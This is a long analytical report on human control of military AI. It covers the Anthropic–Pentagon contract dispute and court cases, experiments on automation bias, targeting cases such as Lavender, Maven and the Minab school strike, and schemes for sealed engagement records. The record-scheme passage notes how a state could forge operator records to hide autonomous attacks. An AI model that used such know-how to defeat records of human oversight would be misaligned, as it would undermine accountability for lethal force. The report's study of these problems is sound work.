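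In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be.

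At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 27 February to accept the clause or be designated a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a company's products out of sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with it.

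Anthropic's restriction was stricter than the department's own policy, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after review. But Anthropic could not enforce the restriction technically, and the court found that it was "a purely contractual limit". The company could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The restriction also largely did not apply to decision support, so a person could still use Claude's analysis when choosing what to bomb.

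Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. The wording OpenAI published allows the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, but says the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This adds little to what the department's policy already forbids. OpenAI also pointed to technical safeguards, including its own "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge, since his company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the customer.

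Earlier resistance to military work came from employees. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 Google workers signed a letter asking the company to cancel its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and never to build "warfare technology". Anthropic's position was narrower, because it wanted to keep selling to the military and objected to only two uses.

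### Who should set the limits

Both sides accept that a company may refuse to sell. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may "decline its business". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The two sides disagree about whether a company that sells a product may still control some of the product's lawful uses.

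The case for letting a supplier limit how the military uses its AI is that the supplier knows how the product fails. Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. A use can be lawful in principle but beyond what a particular product can do safely. Makers of engines and medicines routinely limit how customers may use them. But the department also tests each new Claude model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision, so it has evidence about the product too.

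One argument against limits set by suppliers is that voters cannot remove a company's chief executive as they can a president, and a company can change its terms without public debate. Different suppliers might also impose different limits on parts of the same operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court that, in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would need to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. If his account is accurate, this is a serious objection to that arrangement, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to respond. Private limits would also not always protect civilians, since a supplier with other values could forbid investigators to use its software to examine suspected war crimes.

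The democratic argument supports limits set by law more than it supports an "any lawful use" clause. Congress has not decided how much human control autonomous weapons need, and the executive branch can rewrite its own policy. Such a clause therefore leaves the decision mostly to the department buying the software.

Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous warfare was that Claude was not yet reliable enough, which implies that a more reliable model might remove the objection. Someone who thinks a person must make every decision to kill would want a restriction that applies however reliable the software becomes.

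### Two courts, two answers

The government excluded Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the exclusions in separate courts. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* notes that the department did not simply wind down its relationship with the company through ordinary procurement channels.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. The law at issue there, section 3252, deals with the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. Lin found that Anthropic did not meet this definition, that the government had denied it a fair process, and that officials had unlawfully punished it for criticising them. She noted that Michael emailed Anthropic the day after the formal designation to say the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The ruling leaves the department free to end its contracts lawfully and buy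 from someone else.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The definition covers anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department cannot rely on models that never change.

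Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring subversion and deceit, and did not think the law was meant for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* summarises advice from lawyers at Blank Rome that contractors should consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

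The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore stands for now, while the one under section 3252 does not. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was listed as ongoing in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

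Neither case turned on whether a person must approve a strike. The judges reviewed how the government had treated a supplier.

### Who could go to court

Directive 3000.09 binds people inside the department, and their superiors can discipline them for ignoring it. An outsider probably could not enforce it in court, because American judges rarely treat internal policy as a source of rights and are reluctant to review military decisions. In 2010 the full D.C. Circuit dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed, because it held that the decision to strike was a political question. A family suing over a bombing that happened because an official skipped a review would face the same obstacle.

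The defence acts require reports to Congress, whose most practical remedy for a breach is to withhold money. Regulators and courts can enforce the human-oversight rules in the European and Korean laws against civilian suppliers and users, but nobody can use those rules to challenge a purely military system.

A supplier could sue over a breach of its usage policy. Anthropic reached the department through partner companies that had agreed to its terms, so its claim might be against a partner rather than the government. Anthropic would also have to learn of the breach, and it could not see how the department used the model. Even if it won, the usual remedy is money, awarded after the breach has happened.

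A company that the government has excluded has the clearest right to go to court. Under the 2018 law, it can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of being notified (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). If it wins, the court can lift the exclusion, but the department can still buy AI from a supplier that doesn't ask for limits.

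## What human supervisors achieve in practice

Most of the rules described so far rely on a person to notice when a machine is wrong. Experiments and recent wars offer some evidence of how often people do.

Human supervisors can err in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. Either tendency can lead to civilian deaths, and measures that reduce one may increase the other.

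### Experiments with civilians

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that commanders could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, so controllers would need software to help them pick one for a new target. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether that software should recommend a missile or only list the options.

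Sixty-four engineering students trained for about an hour and a half and then solved two problems on paper. Both problems came with a table of missiles, targets and times, and one table also had circles showing how well the software rated each of three missiles for the new target. For half the students, the top-rated missile was the wrong choice because the software could not take account of a piece of intelligence that the students had.

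The recommendations made the students faster but no more accurate overall. Students given a wrong recommendation made significantly more wrong choices than those given a right one, although they had enough information to reject it. Each student made only one decision with the software's help, and did so on paper, so this is weak evidence about trained controllers. Cummings and Guerlain still considered the risk serious enough to change the design of their next prototype, in which the software would find every suitable missile without recommending one.

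Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, then offered an opinion that was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answers, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

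People with a moderate AI background were the most likely to switch their answers to follow the AI. They did so an estimated 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But the differences are small, and switching was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. It is more worrying that participants were slightly more likely to follow an adviser described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", although its advice was no more accurate.

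*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people deferred far more. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which it had been. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong, and its opinions were in fact random.

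When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67 per cent in the second (423 participants). In the first experiment, people were right 72 per cent of the time before hearing the robot, but only 54 per cent after it disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. People who changed their minds had been less confident to begin with. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task resembles no real targeting procedure, but the results show that a human check is worth little when the person has only a faint memory to weigh against the machine's opinion.

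### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Members of the armed forces seem less likely than civilians to follow wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the aircraft task in May 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, 8.3 per cent of cadets' answers and 18.2 per cent of civilians' answers followed its advice, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

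Military training may explain part of the gap, but the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft. They answered 77 per cent of the practice questions correctly. The civilians answered 52 per cent correctly, barely better than chance, so they had little reason to trust themselves over the AI. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but it cannot remove every difference in skill between the groups.

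Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion is more common than bias. That figure probably overstates distrust. They analysed about as many rounds as there were easy rounds with AI advice, so their count appears to include rounds in which the participant had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

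*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, points more clearly towards aversion to algorithms. It describes two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause much collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that more detailed information removed the difference.

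This study is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. But it compares trust in software with trust in an officer, and someone who trusts software less might still fail to spot a wrong target from either. Shereshevsky himself warns that it is a single study with clear limitations.

In a third study, AI advice made no detectable difference. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian officer cadets to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached who might be carrying a rifle, a camera or a phone. Some clips had labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels significantly changed how often the cadets chose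 correctly between shooting and holding fire. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels might be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The Australian cadets could see what the stranger was holding, while Holbrook's participants had to remember a mark they could no longer see. An analyst who approves names on a machine-made list is more like Holbrook's participants, because the analyst sees a file and not the person. The Israeli personnel became cautious when they knew that many civilians might die, but such caution is a safeguard only if the estimate of civilian harm is roughly right.

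None of these experiments reproduces weeks of repetitive approvals by tired people at war. Surveys of attitudes, such as the one of officers at American war colleges in Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), can't fill that gap either. Repetition probably matters, because a supervisor has little reason to study the next case after a system has been right 500 times. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that people make more errors of automation bias when the machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

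### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The people in charge trusted these classifications.

Automation bias in the individual operators explains only part of this. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because units habitually relied on the automated settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses Patriot as its example of bias that comes from an organisation's policies and procedures. Operators also may die if they wait for certainty while a real missile is approaching the battery.

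The crews also had little information to check the machine against. British investigators found that the battery that hit the Tornado lacked its full communications equipment and could not see the wider air picture. A working link to a headquarters that knew where the Tornado was would have helped much more than a second person looking at the same radar symbol.

### The Lavender lists

In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported that the Israeli military was using a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary of the investigation, Lavender scored each resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Another program, called "Where's Daddy", alerted soldiers when a marked man had returned home.

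The magazine relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people, and that the military had checked a sample and found errors in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, also maintains that only a commander may make the final decision to use force. It describes standard procedures for confirming that a target is military and for limiting civilian harm, but acknowledges the criticism that targets are produced too quickly for meaningful judgement.

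Kahn and colleagues, citing a later investigation by *The Washington Post*, also think the reports of approvals within seconds are probably wrong and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. On this account, the problem remains but lies with the commander instead of the analyst. If a commander lowers the score a person needs to become a target, more names go on the list, and more of them are likely to be wrong, before any analyst opens a file.

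If the reported figures are right, an error rate of 10 per cent among 37,000 people means 3,700 were wrongly marked. Reviewing all 37,000 at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Checking that the target is a man would catch the few errors in which the software had marked a woman, but not those in which it had mistaken a male teacher or police officer for a fighter. These figures do not show how many people died by mistake, because the 37,000 counts people marked, not people attacked. Neither side has published records of how long reviewers spent.

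### A thousand targets in a day

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines images with other intelligence to help staff find and process targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it before 2026 to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. They write that in the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

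A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have longer than that for each target, because several people can work at once and planners can examine fixed sites, such as bases, weeks before a war. The table shows how much work reviewers would have if they checked all 1,000 on the day itself.

| Review of each target | Total working time | Eight-hour shifts needed |
|---|---|---|
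| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 5 |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 42 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 125 |

If each review takes 20 minutes, 14 reviewers must be at work around the clock, without breaks. If each takes 20 seconds, one person could finish in under six hours. Requiring a second, independent reviewer would double the total review time.

Forty-two shifts a day is not much for an armed force that can strike 1,000 targets, so the pace of a campaign does not by itself excuse a 20-second review. But a team reduced to 20 people cannot fill that many shifts. Even if all 20 spent 12 hours a day only reviewing targets, they would have about 14 minutes for each one.

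A 20-minute check delays each strike by 20 minutes, but it need not reduce the number of strikes if enough people work in parallel. The delay matters little when the target is a building, but it could give a missile launcher time to drive away. The estimate of 14 people covers only desk work. Obtaining new satellite images or drone footage of 1,000 places would take far more people, though this step may be the most likely to reveal a mistake.

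### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American airstrike was a war crime. Death tolls vary across reports, but in all of them most of the dead were children.

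The public knows much less about why it happened. The US military began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek found that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

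The fullest account of the causes comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited officials involved in the unreleased review. According to Erfan's (2026) summary of the investigation, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, two Tomahawk missiles struck the school and its grounds and killed at least 123 children. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan's headline overstates this, because AI was one of several causes and the Pentagon has published no finding. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

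Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This could be true even if Bloomberg is right, because software that works as designed can retrieve an old record, report its contents correctly, and still put a school on a target list.

It is also unclear what the people in the chain did. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

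If Petraeus is right, a human approved the strike, as most proposed rules require. Whether more time would have helped depends on what the reviewer could consult. An hour with an outdated image might have led to the same decision as 20 seconds, but a recent image, or a colleague whose job was to look for schools and hospitals near targets, could have changed it. According to Erfan, the staff cuts had "gutted" the office responsible for protecting civilians, so they may have mattered as much as the software.

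### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, the radio link limits human supervision more than the number of targets does. Jamming often cuts the connection between a small attack drone and its pilot near the end of the flight, so both Ukraine and Russia have fitted some drones with software that keeps the camera on a target the pilot has selected and steers the drone into it.

A person has chosen the target, so the American directive would class such a drone as semi-autonomous. But the pilot cannot call off the attack once the link is lost. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. Little is likely to change in that time near a trench where no civilians live, but in a town a passer-by could come round a corner and the drone would continue its attack.

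The pilot's choice of target also has less control over what the drone hits if the software loses track of that target. Suppose a lorry disappears behind smoke and the drone then locks on to the nearest similar shape. If that shape is another lorry, the software has in effect selected a new target, though it was meant only to follow the old one. A drone that abandons the attack when it loses its lock avoids this, but more of its attacks fail.

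There is little good evidence on how often such drones hit the wrong thing. Armies and manufacturers publicise hit rates, but these do not show whether a drone hit what the pilot chose, or whether what it hit was still a lawful target. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This is informed testimony, but it does not measure how often such drones make errors.

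Kahn and colleagues note that Ukraine also uses decision-support systems, including Delta, to combine sensor data and recommend actions. A pilot may therefore rely on one piece of software to locate the enemy and another to complete the attack. The quality of the human decision between those steps depends on the pilot's own view of the target.

### What might improve supervision

Training is the most obvious remedy, and the West Point results give some reason for optimism. But Kahn and colleagues did not give a course to some cadets and not others, so they cannot show that training caused the difference. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI might even make people overconfident. CSET found that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. If warnings explain why the Australian cadets ignored the labels, the same warnings would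 have made them ignore correct labels too.

Supervisors most need to learn where a particular system fails. An analyst who knows that a program confuses school buses with troop carriers can look for school buses. General advice to be sceptical gives the analyst no reason to doubt one entry more than another.

*Changing the interface* can make independent checking easier. Cummings and Guerlain removed the computer's recommendation, so controllers had to compare the options themselves. This works better for choosing among a few missiles than for searching millions of images, where the machine must at least suggest where to look. An interface can also show the source and age of each piece of evidence. Displaying the date in large type on a satellite image might help more than showing a confidence score calculated from that image.

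The effect of explanations is harder to assess. In the Israeli experiments they reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But if an explanation only makes people approve the software's recommendations more often, it does harm whenever the software is wrong, even though it helps when the software is right. A fair test would include wrong recommendations with convincing explanations.

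Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. A similar approach reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. Their own experiments suggest that this may not be enough when people have little evidence to think about. Participants answered before the robot spoke, with as much time as they wanted, and most still changed their answer when it disagreed.

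*Limits on tempo* would stop an army from approving more targets than its reviewers can examine. If the limit were based on staffing, a headquarters with five reviewers on duty and 20 minutes of review per target could approve 15 targets an hour. To approve more, commanders would have to add reviewers. But a limit based only on time could be met with little benefit, since a reviewer can spend 20 minutes on a file that contains nothing new. It would be better to limit approvals to the number of targets for which staff can obtain recent evidence. No such limit could apply to a ship's defence against incoming missiles.

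Shereshevsky argues for fewer targets on different grounds. He imagines a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. If AI removes that practical limit, an army could cause far more destruction even if every attack were lawful, and better review of each target would not prevent this.

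Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a professor of international law, have proposed stricter rules for strikes that use decision-support software. Under one rule, an attack would be presumed unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number. Another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits it would be hard to define "high-value", and that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians. It is also unclear whether an army without the software would cause less destruction or would choose its targets less carefully.

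Armies could also measure how often their reviewers catch errors. Airport security software inserts fictitious images of weapons into luggage scans to test whether staff notice them. A targeting headquarters could plant errors in the same way, such as a file whose images are five years old or whose coordinates belong to a clinic, provided that the system made it impossible to strike the planted targets. Catching nine out of ten would be evidence that the check worked, while catching only one would alert the army to the problem before a real clinic appeared on the list.

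### When a check protects civilians

The value of a review depends on how many errors the reviewer catches and how many sound recommendations the reviewer rejects. Let *e* be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct ones that the reviewer rejects by mistake. After the review:

- the share of all recommendations that are wrong but still approved is *e*(1 − *c*)
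- the share that are correct but rejected is (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and is wrong about 100. A reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the rest prevents 50 mistaken attacks and loses 45 lawful targets. Losing a lawful target usually means losing some military advantage, which the army may recover the next day, but nobody can undo a strike on a school. Wrong rejections may matter more in air defence, where rejecting a correct warning can let a missile through.

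This calculation assumes that a reviewer can only remove targets. Holbrook's participants could also reclassify civilians as enemies, and the robot influenced their decisions in both directions. A procedure avoids that danger if it lets a reviewer veto the software's proposals but requires a fresh investigation before anyone adds a target.

As software improves, the reviewer may contribute less. Suppose the old version makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and the reviewer catches 50, leaving 50 mistaken attacks. The new version makes only 10 mistakes, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches one, leaving nine. Fewer attacks are mistaken, even though the reviewer now catches a tenth of the software's mistakes instead of half. If only results matter, the army might do better to spend the reviewer's salary on gathering intelligence.

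A check is a formality if the reviewer sees only what the software used, cannot find out anything more, or has no practical freedom to refuse. The reported 20-second approvals fit that description, and so would a longer review of an outdated file if nobody could request a new image. The Patriot crews could in principle refuse to fire, but they had little information to justify refusing. A drone pilot with live video has the information and the power to refuse, as long as the radio link holds.

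## Proving and punishing a failure of human control

After a strike, outsiders can rarely tell whether a person weighed the decision, approved it without thinking or had no part in it. A drone looks the same in the air and in the wreckage whether a pilot approves every target or nobody approves any, because the difference is in the software. The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that this difference can be as small as a switch. A weapon that already finds, tracks and ranks targets but waits for a person's "go" signal becomes fully autonomous once that signal is no longer required.

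### What a weapons review can show

Each state reviews its own weapons before use, and when a weapon uses AI, the verdict depends heavily on test results. To be 95 per cent confident that recognition software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier less than once in 1,000 times, reviewers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a mistake. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those of the trials, so tests in a desert are weak evidence of how the software will perform in a snow-covered town.

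An update can make those results out of date. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a November 2026 proposal, would have armed forces register each system with the exact state of its model and tie the weapons review to that state. An inspector general could then see at once that lawyers had approved version 4 while the squadron was flying version 7. But the register would show only that the software had changed. Correcting a menu label and adding a new class of target both produce a new version, so somebody must still decide which changes need a new review.

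Software that learns during a mission is harder to review, because each change produces a version nobody has tested. An army can avoid this by freezing the model in flight, training a new version at base and reviewing it before the next mission. But then the weapon can't adapt when the enemy changes its camouflage halfway through the day. A compromise would let the weapon adjust a few settings, such as the camera's sensitivity, within tested limits, but not its description of a target.

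Keeping the old versions also matters for later trials. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, point out that investigators may be unable to reconstruct what a system did if it has changed since the attack. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that a device that has worked without a radio link return its records afterwards, each tied to the rules it carried at launch. Its worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

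Even an excellent review proves only that people are able to control the weapon, not that they did so on a particular occasion.

### What inspectors could find

Arms inspectors usually look for a physical difference. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts. Nobody has a comparable test for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

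In a few cases, a weapon's hardware shows whether it attacks without human control. An aircraft with neither a cockpit nor a radio link almost certainly attacks by itself, but one with both may also be able to, as Gubrud (2014) acknowledged in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*. Inspectors would learn more by reading the software, but states would resist this, and programmers can write code that is hard to interpret. An army could also install different software after the inspectors leave.

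Cryptography can partly solve that last problem, because a computer can prove which model produced an output without revealing the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a method that took 803 seconds to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. That is far too slow during an attack, but the method might serve an inquiry afterwards, especially since a drone's vision software is usually much smaller. The proof would not show whether a person had approved the model's choice.

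Gubrud and Altmann expected the development and testing of powerful autonomous weapons to be hard to hide. This is still plausible for swarms of large aircraft, but less so for cheap drones with commercial chips. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, argues that traditional arms control is obsolete because the technology has civilian origins. Political reluctance is an obstacle too. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a "challenge inspection" of one another, but none has ever taken place.

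Gubrud proposed requiring states to show that a person controlled a given use of force, instead of showing that a weapon has no autonomous mode, which may be impractical.

### A sealed record of each engagement

Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme for remotely controlled weapons, under a treaty that bans most autonomous ones and creates an organisation to check compliance. It works as follows:

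1. The operator and the commander responsible carry physical keys that contain their identity codes. The weapon will not operate without them.
2. The console stores what the operator sees, the commands it receives, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The stretch of data up to and including the order to attack becomes the record of the engagement, which the state keeps.
3. A "glass box" on the console stores the time of the order and a *hash* of the record. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. The box is "glass" because its hardware and software are open for anyone to study.
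4. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon. This box also detects the shot and stores its time, with a hash of the weapon's own data.
5. Inspectors visit from time to time, check that the boxes work and copy the hashes into a central store.
6. After a suspicious attack, the organisation asks the state for its record and computes the hash again. A match means that nobody has altered the record since the box sealed it.

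If the console's box records the order at 14:03:16 and the weapon's box records the shot at 14:03:19, the times are consistent with human control. If the shot came at 14:03:12, the order cannot have caused it. The hash on the weapon also shows that it was in contact with that console.

The scheme can establish the order of events and protect the record from later tampering, but Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove who gave a command, since a sergeant can use a colonel's key. A state could also write a program that issues the order automatically and feeds the console a fake video of someone's hands. Sealing the record instantly leaves little time for forgery, but this was better protection in 2013 than it is now that software can generate convincing video quickly.

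The glass boxes would also need protection from tampering, because the army they monitored would hold them almost all the time. Under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who brought their own measuring equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host country could take it partly apart for eight hours and kept it in its own facility between uses. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls it an open problem to prove that such equipment has not been tampered with.

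Many of today's drones also explode on their targets, which destroys the box on the weapon. The console's half of the record would survive and could prove that a pilot selected a lorry, but not that the drone hit the same lorry after losing contact. For the six-hour radar munition, the record would end at launch. It could still show the search area, time limit and target type that the commander set, which is most of what a commander is expected to control under the Geneva drafts.

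A sealed record could be more useful for reviewing an analyst who approves items on a machine-made list than for the weapons it was designed for. It could show which images the analyst opened, how old they were and how many seconds passed before each approval. A log of 300 approvals at 20 seconds each, with no image opened, would be strong evidence that the analyst did not deliberate, although a log cannot record deliberation itself.

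*Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that the European AI Act, a civilian law, treats keeping logs and human oversight as distinct duties, so a company can keep perfect logs of a system that nobody watches. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would also be too short for war, since the American inquiry into the Minab school strike has already lasted longer.

No treaty body exists to collect the hashes, and none is expected. At the November conference in Geneva, Russia rejected even the word "negotiate" (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 called for effective internal investigation of incidents and gave outsiders no role. A willing state could still deposit its hashes with a neutral government. The hashes would not reveal what happened in an attack, but their time stamps would show when and how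 often the state attacked.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Records help to find the person at fault only if there is one. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that with a truly autonomous weapon there might be none, a situation that later writers call a responsibility gap. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
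2. The candidates are the designers, the commander who sends the weapon out, and the machine.
3. Designers are not to blame if they gave warning that the machine might choose badly, since they cannot predict its choices.
4. The commander cannot predict or control those choices either.
5. Nobody can punish a machine, because it cannot suffer.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow compared these weapons to child soldiers, whom a commander cannot fully control and who are too young to bear the blame themselves.

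The opening premise is a demanding moral claim. A missile with a faulty fin may hit a house even though everyone involved took proper care, and few people conclude that missiles are impermissible. Sparrow can answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a fin, chooses its target. But if Heller is right that such weapons only carry out what people decided, hitting the wrong target is another kind of malfunction. The premise appeals most to those who think that a person must be responsible for every killing. Someone who cares only about results could accept a gap in responsibility if the weapon killed fewer civilians.

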